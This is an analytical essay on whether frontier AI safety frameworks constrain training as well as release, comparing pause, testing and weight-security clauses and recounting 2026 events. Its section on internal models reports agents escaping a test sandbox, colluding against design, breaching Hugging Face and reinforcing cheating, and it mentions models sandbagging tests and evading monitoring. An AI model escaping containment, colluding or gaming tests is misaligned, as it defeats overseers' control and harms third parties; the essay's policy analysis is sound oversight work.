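# Should frontier AI safety commitments constrain training, not only deployment?

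## What do company safety frameworks require while a model is still being trained?

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the highest level of capability of its time. The companies that build such models publish safety frameworks, which are policies on the severe risks their most capable models could pose, such as helping people make biological weapons, automating cyberattacks, or escaping human control. Anthropic published the first, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. By December 2025, twelve companies had a framework, according to *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), a comparison by METR, a research group that evaluates AI models.

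Critics say the frameworks bind companies mainly at release, even though thieves could steal a dangerous model, or its developer could lose control of it, well before then. Defenders reply that companies have also promised to guard unreleased models and to pause training if their safeguards don't keep up. Readers can settle part of this dispute by checking the frameworks' wording.

### From pretraining to release

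In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next piece of text across an enormous body of data, which takes weeks or months on thousands of chips. This produces the model's weights, the learned numbers that make it up, and anyone who copies them can run the model. Engineers save intermediate copies, called checkpoints, during the run, so the model can be tested or stolen long before the run ends.

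In the next stage, reinforcement learning, M attempts tasks such as repairing software or solving mathematical problems, often with tools, and the company adjusts the weights to favour behaviour that scored well. M now runs code on the company's machines as well as predicting text. "Training" here means both stages.

After that, the company's own staff and systems start using M, perhaps to write the code for its successor. This is internal deployment, and some models never go beyond it. External deployment, or release, makes M available to customers or the public. Development covers everything the company does to M before release, including training, testing and research use. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from November 2026, divides the stages in nearly the same way, with separate safeguards for research, internal deployment and external deployment. In practice the stages overlap.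 For example, staff may be using one checkpoint of M while reinforcement learning continues on another.

### If-then commitments and the four duties

Most frameworks rest on a logic that Holden Karnofsky set out in *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction*, a 2024 paper for the Carnegie Endowment. A company commits in advance to having safeguards Y in place if a model has capability X, and to delaying deployment, development or both if Y is not ready in time. In Karnofsky's leading example, X is the ability to walk a novice through building a weapon of mass destruction, and Y is an assurance that ordinary users cannot easily get that help from the model. The level of ability that triggers the commitment is called a capability threshold. The approach appeals partly because people who disagree about when a danger will arrive can still agree on what to do if it does, and because nobody has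 to slow down for a danger that has not appeared.

If a company delays only deployment and not development, it can train M far past the threshold, keep the weights and use M in-house for as long as it likes. A company that first tests M just before release will learn that M crossed the threshold only after training is over, when a promise to pause training can apply only to M's successor.

Four separate duties can apply before release:

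- testing the model during training, so that somebody knows when it crosses a threshold
- securing the weights against theft
- stopping, if the model crosses a threshold and the safeguards are not ready (a pause commitment)
- justifying a run before it starts, with evidence that it is safe enough to go ahead. In its full form this is a safety case, a structured argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power use.

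Requirements to test and secure a model take money and time but leave the company free to train what it wants. Requirements to pause training or to justify it in advance can take that freedom away. A pause commitment lets training continue until someone shows danger, while a duty to justify requires someone to show safety before training begins.

### What the companies promised in Seoul

Sixteen companies signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at the AI Seoul Summit in May 2024, and four more have joined since. They agreed to assess their models' risks before deployment and, "as appropriate, before and during training", and to protect unreleased weights with robust security controls. They also agreed to define thresholds beyond which a risk would be intolerable and, in the extreme, "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they could not keep the risk below those thresholds.

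Read literally, that last promise goes further than most of the companies' later frameworks, because it can cover a model that does not exist yet. But each company chooses its own thresholds, the phrase "as appropriate" lets it decide when to test, and the commitments came with no enforcement. Their practical effect therefore depends on the frameworks.

### Anthropic, versions 1.0 to 2.2

The first version of Anthropic's framework sorted models into AI Safety Levels (ASLs), modelled on laboratory biosafety levels, with stricter security and deployment standards at each level. Anthropic committed to testing for the next level's dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute, including during a training run. Effective compute counts better algorithms as well as more computation. Anthropic would also test every three months to catch gains from later tuning. It acknowledged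 that the scheme implicitly required it to pause training more powerful models whenever scaling outpaced its ability to meet the safety standards.

By version 2.2, in 2025, the implied duty had become an explicit clause, which *Common Elements* reproduces. If a model needed the ASL-3 safeguards and Anthropic could not implement them immediately, the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer could approve interim measures that gave the same assurance. If interim measures were not possible either, Anthropic would withdraw the model from use and, if the gap was in security, delete its weights. It also would not train a model of comparable or greater capability. It would compare the model in pretraining with the one that needed the safeguards and, if the new model was comparable or stronger, "pause training until we have implemented the ASL-3 Security Standard".

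The pause therefore depended on security, since this clause let training continue past the threshold once Anthropic had put the ASL-3 protections in place and established that they were sufficient for the model. The standard covered attacks by criminal groups, terrorists, corporate spies, Anthropic's own employees and state programmes that attack broadly, but not by a state that singled Anthropic out with novel methods. The testing requirements had loosened a little, because the fourfold trigger remained but the calendar trigger had gone from three months to six. Even so, Anthropic had accepted duties to test, to secure and to stop, and had linked them unusually closely. It kept the clause until it adopted version 3 in 2026.

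### OpenAI, from the beta to version 2

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023) restricted training as well as release. It rated every model low, medium, high or critical in each category of risk, once before mitigations and once after. OpenAI would release only models that scored medium or below after mitigations, and would continue developing only those that scored high or below. It also planned to run its evaluations at every doubling of effective compute during training.

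Version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) replaced post-mitigation scores with two capability thresholds, High and Critical, in three areas: biological and chemical weapons, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. OpenAI had come to think that re-running capability tests on a safeguarded model was a flawed way to judge the safeguards.

OpenAI rates a model High if it significantly increases an existing route to severe harm, defined as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Such a model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, and security controls while OpenAI is still developing it. The controls include restricted access, layered defences, round-the-clock monitoring and outside audits. If the model is rated High for cybersecurity, OpenAI also requires protection against misalignment, meaning the model pursuing harmful ends of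 its own, before any large-scale internal deployment. If it is rated High for self-improvement, the only safeguards OpenAI lists are security controls. A model at that level would help as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, and a company would want to use such a model in-house.

OpenAI's Critical level means a kind of threat with no ready precedent. In cybersecurity, one test is whether a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended systems without human help. At that level, OpenAI promised to "halt further development" until it had specified safeguards and security controls that would meet a Critical standard.

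The verb "specified" is weaker than it first looks. OpenAI could lift the halt by writing down a standard. Elsewhere in version 2 it does require that safeguards at Critical sufficiently reduce the risk during development, so a written standard alone would not discharge its duties, but OpenAI judges sufficiency itself. The chief executive, or someone the chief executive names, takes the final decision. An internal Safety Advisory Group makes recommendations, leadership can act without it, and the board can reverse the outcome. OpenAI also said that it expected to update the framework before it had any Critical model. That makes the halt read like a placeholder, one that would bind only if the rewriting came late. (A competitor clause, too, allows OpenAI to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model without comparable ones.)

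Testing is the weaker half of version 2, which drops the doubling rule. OpenAI now tests mainly before deployments, including internal deployments of significant new agents. It tests a checkpoint during development only if its forecasts suggest a severe risk before release. The duties at Critical also cover models that OpenAI forecasts will reach that level, so OpenAI could stop early if it took its forecasts seriously. But if a model exceeds those forecasts partway through reinforcement learning, version 2 doesn't guarantee a test that would reveal it. This became a practical question on 1 September 2026, when OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that it had its first Critical model.

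### Google DeepMind, version 3.1

Google DeepMind works under version 3.1 of Google's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026), dated 17 April. In *Google raises security to level 2+*, Rijo (2026) found no newer version on the company's list in late September.

Google calls its main thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Three concern misuse (weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation) and two concern AI research. The lower research level applies once a model has sped up AI progress substantially beyond its historical rate. The higher applies once a model can do the whole job of any Google team working on AI capabilities, at about the same cost. Google also sets alert thresholds slightly below the critical levels, in case a model reaches a critical level before the next assessment.

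Version 3.1 of Google's framework is unusually clear about what each stage requires. When a model reaches a misuse level, Google must judge that its deployment mitigations, such as trained refusals and monitoring of users, have made the remaining risk acceptable. This judgment is "required only for external deployment, not internal deployment or further development". For the AI research levels, the requirement also covers high-risk internal deployment, such as staff using a model to automate research or build security infrastructure, but not further development. The corresponding passage on AI research in version 3.0, as quoted by METR, did not contain the exemption for further development.

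The remaining measures for training concern security. Google recommends security levels from a scale by the research organisation RAND, which ranks protection by the attacker it should withstand. For the three misuse thresholds, Google recommends "2+", up from level 2 in version 3.0. This is its own addition to the scale, and it strengthens level 2 against insiders and well-resourced non-state groups. Google recommends level 3 at the threshold for accelerating AI research and level 4 at the threshold for fully automating it, with the proviso that the whole industry must adopt level 4. Google says it does not ask for more at the cyber threshold because automated defence and social adaptation can absorb some of the harm from a theft, and tighter security would slow innovation.

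Even the security condition is flexible. Google may continue if it has reached the recommended level or if it "otherwise" finds its security adequate, for instance because it matches what others apply to similar models, or because openly releasing the weights would do more good than harm. Google could therefore meet the condition with weaker security if other developers' security were weak.

Google's firmest assessment commitment applies to a new model's first external deployment. Google also checks later versions for large jumps in capability, typically after a round of post-training (the tuning that follows pretraining), and says that it manages risk throughout development "as appropriate". If M were Google's model and reached the cyber threshold midway through reinforcement learning, Google would have to secure it adequately but could continue training it, and would not have to produce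 a safety case until release.

### Meta, Microsoft, Amazon and xAI

The table gives these four companies' frameworks as they stood in December 2025, from the passages that METR collected.

| Framework | Trigger | Duty during development | Security owed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, *Frontier AI Framework* | Model would "uniquely enable" a route to catastrophe ("critical" risk) | Test an early checkpoint; pause to investigate; stop if mitigation fails | Access for a few experts; anti-theft protection as far as feasible and "commercially practicable" |
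| Microsoft, *Frontier Governance Framework* | Any risk it cannot sufficiently mitigate | Test during and after pretraining; pause development and deployment | At high risk, protection against most cybercrime groups and insiders; more at critical risk |
| Amazon, *Frontier Model Safety Framework* | Model crosses a critical capability threshold | Test during training; no promise to stop (Amazon withholds release) | Protection of weights and guardrails against unauthorised access |
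| xAI, *Risk Management Framework* | Scores on set benchmarks, such as answering fewer than 1 in 20 restricted biology and chemistry queries | None; the scores govern deployment | Protection against a motivated non-state actor, at all times |

Microsoft has the best testing clause of the four because it explicitly covers pretraining and requires the check to be repeated at least every six months. Its promise to pause is the broadest but also the vaguest, because Microsoft alone decides when it cannot mitigate a risk. Meta's promise to pause depends on the word "uniquely". If criminals could get the same help from another company's model, a model would not meet the test, however dangerous it was.

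### Is it "mostly deployment"?

Taken literally, the critics' charge is wrong. Of the twelve frameworks in *Common Elements*, nine contain conditions for halting deployment, eight contain conditions for halting development, and eleven have measures to secure the model weights. Six companies (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and G42, an Emirati firm) have both kinds of halting condition. Magic and NVIDIA have them only for development, while Amazon, xAI and the Korean company Naver have them only for deployment. Cohere has neither. The four companies without a condition for halting development had all signed the Seoul promise not to develop a model whose risks they could not contain.

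METR counted only whether each framework had a clause on development, and the eight clauses differ a great deal in strength. Anthropic and G42 would pause if their security fell short, and Google has a similar condition with more room for judgement. OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft would stop if a model posed a danger they had not found a way to contain. Magic, a small coding company, would halt if its models reached a set score on a coding benchmark before it had built its dangerous-capability tests, and might also pause if a model crossed a red line. NVIDIA refers to "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" but names no trigger in that passage.

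The critics' case is stronger for the risk levels below the top. At Meta's "high" risk level and OpenAI's High threshold, the company withholds release until it has adequate safeguards, but training may continue, in OpenAI's case with stronger security. Google lets training continue past all its thresholds on the same terms. The critics could more accurately say that companies commit to security during training and to most other safeguards at deployment, and that they promise to stop only in the worst cases, based on evidence they often don't have to gather until training is over.

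None of METR's nine common elements requires a company to justify a training run before it starts. OpenAI has come closest to such a requirement, and only recently. It began rewriting its Preparedness Framework in August 2026, according to Constantin (2026), *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, but has not yet published version 3. Its *Frontier Governance Framework*, issued in May to match its practices to Californian and European law, supplements the Preparedness Framework and does not replace it. On 28 September, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that structured safety documentation "should be required before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning training run". It described full safety cases as an aspiration and said it was working on a framework to codify the practice. Such a rule would put the burden of proof on the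 company before each further stretch of reinforcement learning, but pretraining could still begin without this documentation.

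## Which risks arise before release, and would limits on training reduce them?

A rule like the one OpenAI describes would slow training, so it is justified only if some danger arises before release that a check at release would miss. METR's *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (2025) lists three such dangers: outsiders may steal the model, staff may misuse it, or the model may pursue aims that nobody gave it. METR argues that testing before sale works for cars and toys because the customer bears most of the risk. Laboratories that handle dangerous pathogens have to take precautions long before anyone uses their work, and METR thinks developers of powerful AI should too.

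The argument for constraining training needs one more premise, which is that companies may discover a dangerous capability only after training has produced it.

### Stolen weights

Someone who steals a frontier model's weights can run the model without paying to train it and without the company's monitoring. RAND (2024) cites estimates of $78 million to train GPT-4 and nearly $200 million to train Google's Gemini Ultra, but less than half a cent to generate a thousand tokens, or about 750 words.

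METR points out that a company can prevent customers from misusing a model by taking it offline, but the weights can still be stolen after the company stops a training run. A pause that begins once the model is dangerous therefore does little to prevent theft unless the company also deletes the weights, as Anthropic's older framework required in some cases.

RAND interviewed 32 experts and listed 38 ways to steal model weights, most of which attackers have already used somewhere. It also defined the five security levels (SLs) that Google bases its recommendations on.

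| Level | Attacker | Some of what it takes |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and hackers who try targets at random | Ordinary commercial security products, multifactor login |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic or low-priority attempts | Weights kept only on servers, logged access, outside reviews |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, terrorist groups, corporate spies, disgruntled employees | Few people with access, interfaces that resist copying, two independent layers of defence |
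| SL4 | Most standard operations by leading state-backed groups and intelligence agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on how fast data can leave, four layers |
| SL5 | Most top-priority operations by the most capable states | A completely isolated network, eight layers |

*Closing the AI Security Gap*, a 2026 essay, puts the frontier companies at roughly SL3 on RAND's scale, a level that offers no assurance against a determined state. Anthropic and OpenAI describe their security in their own terms. Anthropic says its ASL-3 protections hold against most attackers. But the standard excludes insiders who have, or can request, access to the systems that process weights, as Zach Stein-Perlman of the watchdog AI Lab Watch points out in *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*. Stein-Perlman doubts the rest of the claim too, because many outsiders can hack an insider.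 The exclusion also makes it hard to equate Anthropic's standard with SL3, which is meant to cover insiders. OpenAI says it has "sufficiently minimized" the risks, which is even harder to place on RAND's scale.

When RAND wrote its report, no company could have reached SL5, however much it spent, because some of the necessary equipment did not exist. RAND judged the level "currently not possible" and expected that reaching it would require help from national security agencies. The first revision of *SL5 Standard for AI Security* appeared only in 2026, and Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national programme to reach that level. Some of the experts thought SL3 measures would stop every attacker, while others thought nothing would seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They disagreed most about the measures that would reduce productivity the most.

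Defenders of the frameworks reply that if theft is the problem, companies should fix their security and carry on training. I think this is mostly right about theft, but requiring better security first can itself limit training. Security at the higher levels may take years to build, so a company that promises to have it before training a more dangerous model, as METR recommends, may have to delay that training.

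Securing the weights also leaves training methods exposed. These can leak in a short conversation, according to RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026), and can't be locked away as a single file. A rival who learned them would still need the chips and the data, so this is a slower danger than stolen weights. The larger gap is that good security keeps thieves out, and may stop a model from copying itself out, but does almost nothing to limit what the company does with the model.

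### Models at work inside the company

Apollo Research, a group that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, argues that internal deployment is a major source of risk and that rules for it are largely missing. Its main worry is automated AI research, since a company naturally uses its best model to build the next one. If that model has aims its developers have not noticed, it could influence its successor's code, training data or safety tests. People would also review less of the work as models took over more of it. Apollo also worries that a few people inside a company could gain great power through automated AI research without anyone outside knowing.

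*Closing the AI Security Gap* gives reasons to think that unreleased models may be more dangerous than released ones. Companies keep some versions without the usual safeguards so they can use them for testing, and they deliberately train some models to cheat or deceive so that researchers can study the behaviour. Some of these models have access to the company's training systems, and some may never go through a dangerous-capability test, because nobody plans to release them.

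In July 2026 an unreleased model caused damage outside the company that built it. OpenAI was testing the hacking ability of several models, with fewer safeguards than it applies to its public products. Agents, which are copies of a model working through long tasks on their own, escaped the environment meant to isolate them. They broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, and into parts of OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes most of the activity to a research model the company never meant to release, and calls the incident a "warning shot".

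*Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026), published by METR, reports the findings of outside investigators invited by OpenAI. They counted roughly 1,200 agents that had found a way to communicate, although OpenAI meant to keep them apart. The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored, rather than to steal the answers. The investigators spent six days at OpenAI and had to rely on AI tools, which they describe as often unreliable, for much of the reading. Their remit did not cover what had happened earlier, during training.

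OpenAI's own account is the only source for that part. An agent tried to contact other agents on 12 May, during a training run, and on 26 May an agent reached the internet without permission. One OpenAI team noticed some of this in late May, but the leaders who handled a related security incident in early July did not understand how much it mattered. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports several such signs that OpenAI missed or failed to act on. OpenAI also found that a sophisticated kind of cheating had become more common over one of the runs that contributed to the model, and that training then reinforced it.

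A rule that applied only at release would never have covered this model. A cap on size would probably not have covered it either. OpenAI describes the model as comparable in scale to GPT-5.6 Sol, another of its models, so any cap that allowed Sol would have allowed this model too. A duty to halt the training run when agents first broke out, and to resume only after finding out why, might well have prevented the July attack. Better isolation and monitoring might well have prevented it too, without a halt.

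Defenders can fairly call this a failure of containment and ask for tighter control of internal use instead of limits on training, but the two are hard to separate. A model in reinforcement learning already runs code on the company's machines, so it has to be contained during training. After the attack, OpenAI quarantined the model's weights and delayed its frontier reinforcement learning runs.

### Finding out too late

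Anthropic's first framework required the company to test a model each time its effective compute grew fourfold. If a model became dangerous just after a test, training could increase its effective compute nearly fourfold before the next test. OpenAI once planned to test at every doubling, which would limit that increase to a factor of two.

A company can deal with the rest by adding a safety margin. It sets its alarm at a lower level of ability, which the model should reach a full testing interval before the dangerous level. Even a badly timed test will then raise the alarm before the model reaches the dangerous level. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, call for margins because dangerous capabilities can arise unexpectedly.

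To set the margin, though, the company has to forecast how the model's abilities will grow. Developers can predict fairly well how a model's average error at predicting text will fall as they add compute, but it is much harder to predict when the model will be able to do something specific, such as find unknown flaws in software. Later tuning, better tools and more time to work on a task can each add ability that a test midway through pretraining would not reveal. METR wants companies to forecast more, and I agree that they should. A forecast that could easily be wrong by one doubling of compute can justify early tests and a wide margin, but it isn't precise enough to identify the exact point at which to stop.

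Collman, Rogero and Brewer, in *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence*, point out that a test shows only the least a model can do. The testers may have failed to draw out an ability, or the model may have underperformed on purpose. Nobody knows how often models would have to be tested to catch every important jump in ability.

Thresholds can be vague as well. In *Towards Frontier Safety Policies ‘Plus’*, Pistillo (2025) notes that reasonable observers could differ over what OpenAI's first framework meant by "meaningfully improved assistance" with weapons. Pistillo, who works at Apollo, proposes that standards bodies list "precursory capabilities", the component skills a model needs before it can do something dangerous. Companies would watch for these skills and write safety cases at several milestones in development as well as at deployment.

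This would give earlier warning, but only for the routes to a dangerous capability that somebody had thought of. Collman and colleagues give the example of engineering a pathogen. Practical knowledge of biology might be enough, but so might a general talent for learning new skills, or for planning and delegating a long project. A company that tracked only knowledge of biology would miss a model that became able to engineer a pathogen through one of the other talents.

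### What the critics object to

Siméon Campos and his colleagues at SaferAI, a group that studies risk management, object mainly that companies never say how much risk they will accept. In industries such as nuclear power and aviation, a risk tolerance is the greatest acceptable harm, expressed as a combination of probability and severity. An operator uses it to determine which measurable warning signs to watch for and which safeguards each one requires. A company that sets no tolerance shows how much risk it accepts only through the safeguards it chooses.

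A SaferAI study by Stelling, Campos and colleagues scored twelve frameworks in December 2025 against 65 criteria drawn from those industries. Anthropic came first with 34% and Cohere last with 8%, and the median was 18%. Every company scored below 25% on defining risk tolerances. A company that copied the best existing practice on each criterion would have reached 54%, so the field's youth doesn't fully explain the low scores. The study also found that most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for serious steps, including pausing development.

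These scores measure what companies promise in the documents, and a company may behave better or worse than it promises. Stelling and colleagues also acknowledge that the benchmark is demanding for a new industry. Still, by July 2026 the frameworks had not changed enough to answer the criticism. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated versions were fuller but had "weak teeth" and sometimes lacked quantitative thresholds.

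Stein-Perlman's objection, that companies are vague about their obligations before release, is narrower and easier to act on. When OpenAI published its first framework in 2023, Stein-Perlman welcomed its structure but noted that its deployment commitments seemed to cover only external deployment, whereas Anthropic's also covered internal use. Stein-Perlman also observes that OpenAI seems to believe it meets its own security standard for High models but does not say so explicitly. A company could answer much of this criticism by writing more precisely, without giving up any training.

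Advocates of a pause want far more. Collman, Rogero and Brewer wrote their critique for a series published by MIRI, a research institute that has long warned about superintelligent AI, though they speak only for themselves. They think disaster is the most likely outcome if anyone builds superintelligence at the current level of understanding. They note that Anthropic's framework had standards for deployment and security but none for training, although Anthropic knew that training itself could be dangerous. They want each company to publish an estimate of the total risk it is creating, including risks it has not identified, and to stop if the risk outweighs the benefit, and they expect honest estimates to show that continued scaling is reckless. On that view, only a halt to frontier training runs would be adequate, not more frequent tests or better-placed thresholds.

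This conclusion depends on Collman and colleagues' estimate of the danger. Someone who shares that estimate has little reason to let a frontier training run start. For everyone else, their demand for published numbers is more useful, but it is hard to put into practice. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues, 2026) finds no stable scientific consensus on how to manage these risks, so a regulator who asked today for a proven estimate of total risk might get an invented number or might block every run. Collman and colleagues would accept a guess if the company published it and explained how it was made, and they would treat great uncertainty as a reason for caution.

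### The case against limits on training

Most people who might misuse a model can't steal it, so they need a company to give them access. Release can give that access to millions of people at once. METR argues for earlier controls but acknowledges that testing before release can prevent many harms, including cybercrime through a company's service and the mass spread of knowledge about weapons. If ordinary misuse accounts for most of the danger, safety efforts should focus mainly on release.

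Controls at release can also be selective in a way that limits on training can't. A model that can find software flaws can help both the engineer who repairs them and the criminal who exploits them. A company can answer one request and refuse the other, or offer the full capability only to people it has checked. If it never trains the model, it gives up both uses. Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026) reports that OpenAI made a version of this argument after the break-in, saying capable models could help security teams find and fix weaknesses before attackers reach them. Clem Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, which had just been breached, called for broad access to AI for defenders everywhere.

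Safety research also needs capable models. Researchers can't learn much about how a model evades monitoring from one too weak to try, and they can't test safeguards realistically against a weak attacker. I think this is a good reason to have some capable models to study, but a weaker reason to keep training stronger ones before anyone has understood the previous ones. An exemption for safety research would also be dangerously broad. OpenAI's 2023 framework restricted work on critical-risk models but allowed "safety-enhancing development". Collman and colleagues point out that this might include reinforcement learning from human feedback, a standard way of making models both safer and more useful, and ask what the restriction would then rule out.

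Halting a training run can also leave thousands of chips idle and delay everything useful the model would have done, from medical research to better software, even if no rival takes advantage of the delay. False alarms would cause these losses as well as real ones. Since forecasts are weak and size is a poor guide to behaviour, regulators or companies could easily set a limit so low that it stops harmless models, or so high that it comes into force after the danger has arrived.

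This objection is strong against a fixed cap on compute or capability. It is much weaker against a rule that stops a run once agents have broken out of their test environment, because such a rule needs no forecast and doesn't hinder training that is going well. For the rule to work, someone must recognise the warning and have the authority to stop the run. OpenAI's agents first reached the internet on 26 May, more than six weeks before they attacked Hugging Face.

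## What did companies do when their promises to pause training came due?

At the start of 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI each had a written promise to stop training under certain conditions. Anthropic withdrew its promise in February, before its conditions were met. OpenAI's conditions were met in August. It stopped part of its training for some weeks, then released the model that had triggered the pause.

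### What Anthropic removed

Until Version 3.0 of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) took effect on 24 February, Anthropic had promised to reduce the risk from its own models to an acceptable level whatever its rivals did, and to pause training if its security fell short. The new version separates what Anthropic will do regardless of other companies from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and Anthropic no longer commits to following the industry recommendations on its own.

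The two lists differ most for AI that can automate AI research. Anthropic recommends that any developer of such a model make a strong argument that even users backed by leading states couldn't cause a catastrophe with the model or its stolen weights. That would probably require security around RAND's SL4. Anthropic itself promises a set of projects, including ambitious security research, central logs of all critical development work, and systematic checks on its models' behaviour. It could finish all of these projects and still fall short of the security it recommends for every developer.

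An appendix on competitors contains the remaining promises to delay. They apply only to "highly capable" models, which Anthropic first defined as able to compress two years of 2018–2024 AI progress into one. Anthropic will delay development and deployment in two situations:

- It has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close behind. It will then delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead.
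- It has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make that argument. It will then delay until its own risk reduction is at least as good as theirs.

If a competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could copy at similar cost, Anthropic promises to make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay.

These commitments to delay don't cover a close race in which at least one competitor is careless, even though Anthropic gives that situation as its reason for the rewrite. They also don't cover a model that could help build a new biological weapon but can't yet speed up research that much. Anthropic has to delay only if it has clear or strong evidence, so it can continue when it is uncertain about its rivals. It acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell which situation it is in.

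Version 3.1 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), dated 2 April, adds that the company would "strongly consider pausing" in other cases too. Anthropic (2026) calls this a clarification, in its log of policy changes, that it remains free to pause whenever it sees fit. Any company has that freedom, so the new sentence indicates Anthropic's attitude without obliging it to do anything.

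Version 3.1 also redefines "highly capable". A model now qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost, or if AI research by AI has roughly doubled the pace of progress. In Anthropic's illustration, if better algorithms and more computing power would normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, doubling the pace would multiply it by 81. The remaining promises to delay apply only to models at about the "highly capable" level.

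### Roadmaps and risk reports

Two kinds of document replace the old rule. In one, the Frontier Safety Roadmap, Anthropic sets public goals for security, alignment and other safeguards, and grades its own progress. It says the goals are not hard commitments, but that it will try not to weaken a goal just because it can't meet it. By April it had met one of the first goals, launching its ambitious security projects.

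Every three to six months, Anthropic must report on the risks from its released models and from any internal model that adds significant risk. It must explain why it believes the benefits justify the risks. If it relies heavily on the argument that other companies' models are already dangerous, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps choose the board, must approve the report. Otherwise the chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer decide. Outside review is required only when a report covers a highly capable model and Anthropic has cut so much from the public version that readers can't judge its conclusions.

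Under the old pause rule, outsiders would learn mainly whether Anthropic thought it had crossed a line. A good risk report also shows the company's reasoning, but no finding in the report obliges Anthropic to pause.

### Did Anthropic break its promise?

Anthropic (2026) gave its reasons in a post on the day of the change. It had found capability thresholds far more ambiguous than it expected. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. A long laboratory trial also gave ambiguous results, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished. Anthropic added that governments had moved slowly and that one company might be unable to build the safeguards for the highest levels, as RAND's assessment of SL5 suggested.

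The last reason is the strongest. A company that knows it can't meet its own standard can stop, quietly weaken the standard, or admit that it can't meet it. Anthropic says it considered defining the higher levels in a way that would make compliance easy, but rejected this because it would go against the spirit of the policy.

The argument from ambiguity is weaker. When Anthropic couldn't tell whether a model had crossed a threshold, it applied the safeguards anyway. Ambiguity made it harder to persuade governments and other companies, but the rule still worked inside Anthropic. By the company's account, the old policy led it to build better filters against requests for help with weapons, which it activated in May 2025.

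The charge that Anthropic broke its promise rests on how firmly it had made it. The changelog still describes the 2024 version as keeping a "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards". The timing looks bad too. On 10 February, two weeks before the rewrite, Anthropic said it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research. (Crossing that one required a written case about the risks of misalignment, so it need not have stopped training.)

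Anthropic had always said the policy would change, its board had to approve the change, and it announced the change openly before any pause was due. It is therefore more accurate to say that Anthropic withdrew its promise than that it broke it. But an employee or legislator who had relied on the promise could no longer do so, just as the higher thresholds were getting close.

### An outside test of the risk reports

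METR's *Review of the 'Misalignment in high-stakes settings' section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, published on 20 October 2026, gives some idea of how well the new system works. Anthropic had claimed that the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low as of July. METR's best guess was that this was right, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do such harm, and less because of Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training.

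METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples that Anthropic left out of the public version also led METR to think the company's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

The outside review worked well as disclosure, since the reviewers saw private evidence and published an unflattering opinion of it, but it was a poor substitute for a pause rule. If the risk is low mainly because the models are limited, each more capable model weakens the argument that the risk is low, and a pause rule was meant to govern the decision to train that model. Inadequate security could stop a training run under Anthropic's old policy, whereas under the new one the company can reply to METR's criticism and continue training.

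### OpenAI reaches its Critical threshold

OpenAI's promise to "halt further development" of a Critical model became relevant when its model Astra proved exceptionally good at hacking. The main dates come from OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), September update on Astra, and *Safety overview* (2026).

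| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
|---|---|
| 7 August | Announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in Astra; paused Astra work that didn't meet new security requirements |
| 18 August | Disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on its latest models intended for release; kept its largest planned run on hold while smaller runs continued |
| 28 August | Restarted the large run |
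| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical; judged its safeguards sufficient for release |
| 3 September | Released the model as GPT-6 Astra |

On a generous reading, OpenAI kept its promise. It acted on 7 August, before it was sure of the rating, and the same day it listed controls such as isolated test environments, restricted network access and stronger protection for the weights. The halt was to last only until OpenAI had specified adequate controls, so it could be very short. OpenAI let Astra work continue only where it met the new requirements. Larger runs for future versions of the model stayed on hold longer. By the time OpenAI confirmed the rating, it believed the safeguards were good enough.

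On a stricter reading, OpenAI never halted development, because some of Astra's training and evaluation continued throughout. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) says the framework committed OpenAI to pausing model development at this threshold. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI would "slow down" Astra's development, as the framework required, but the framework's word was "halt". On 18 August, OpenAI said it had defined stronger security requirements over the preceding weeks and had only started to implement them.

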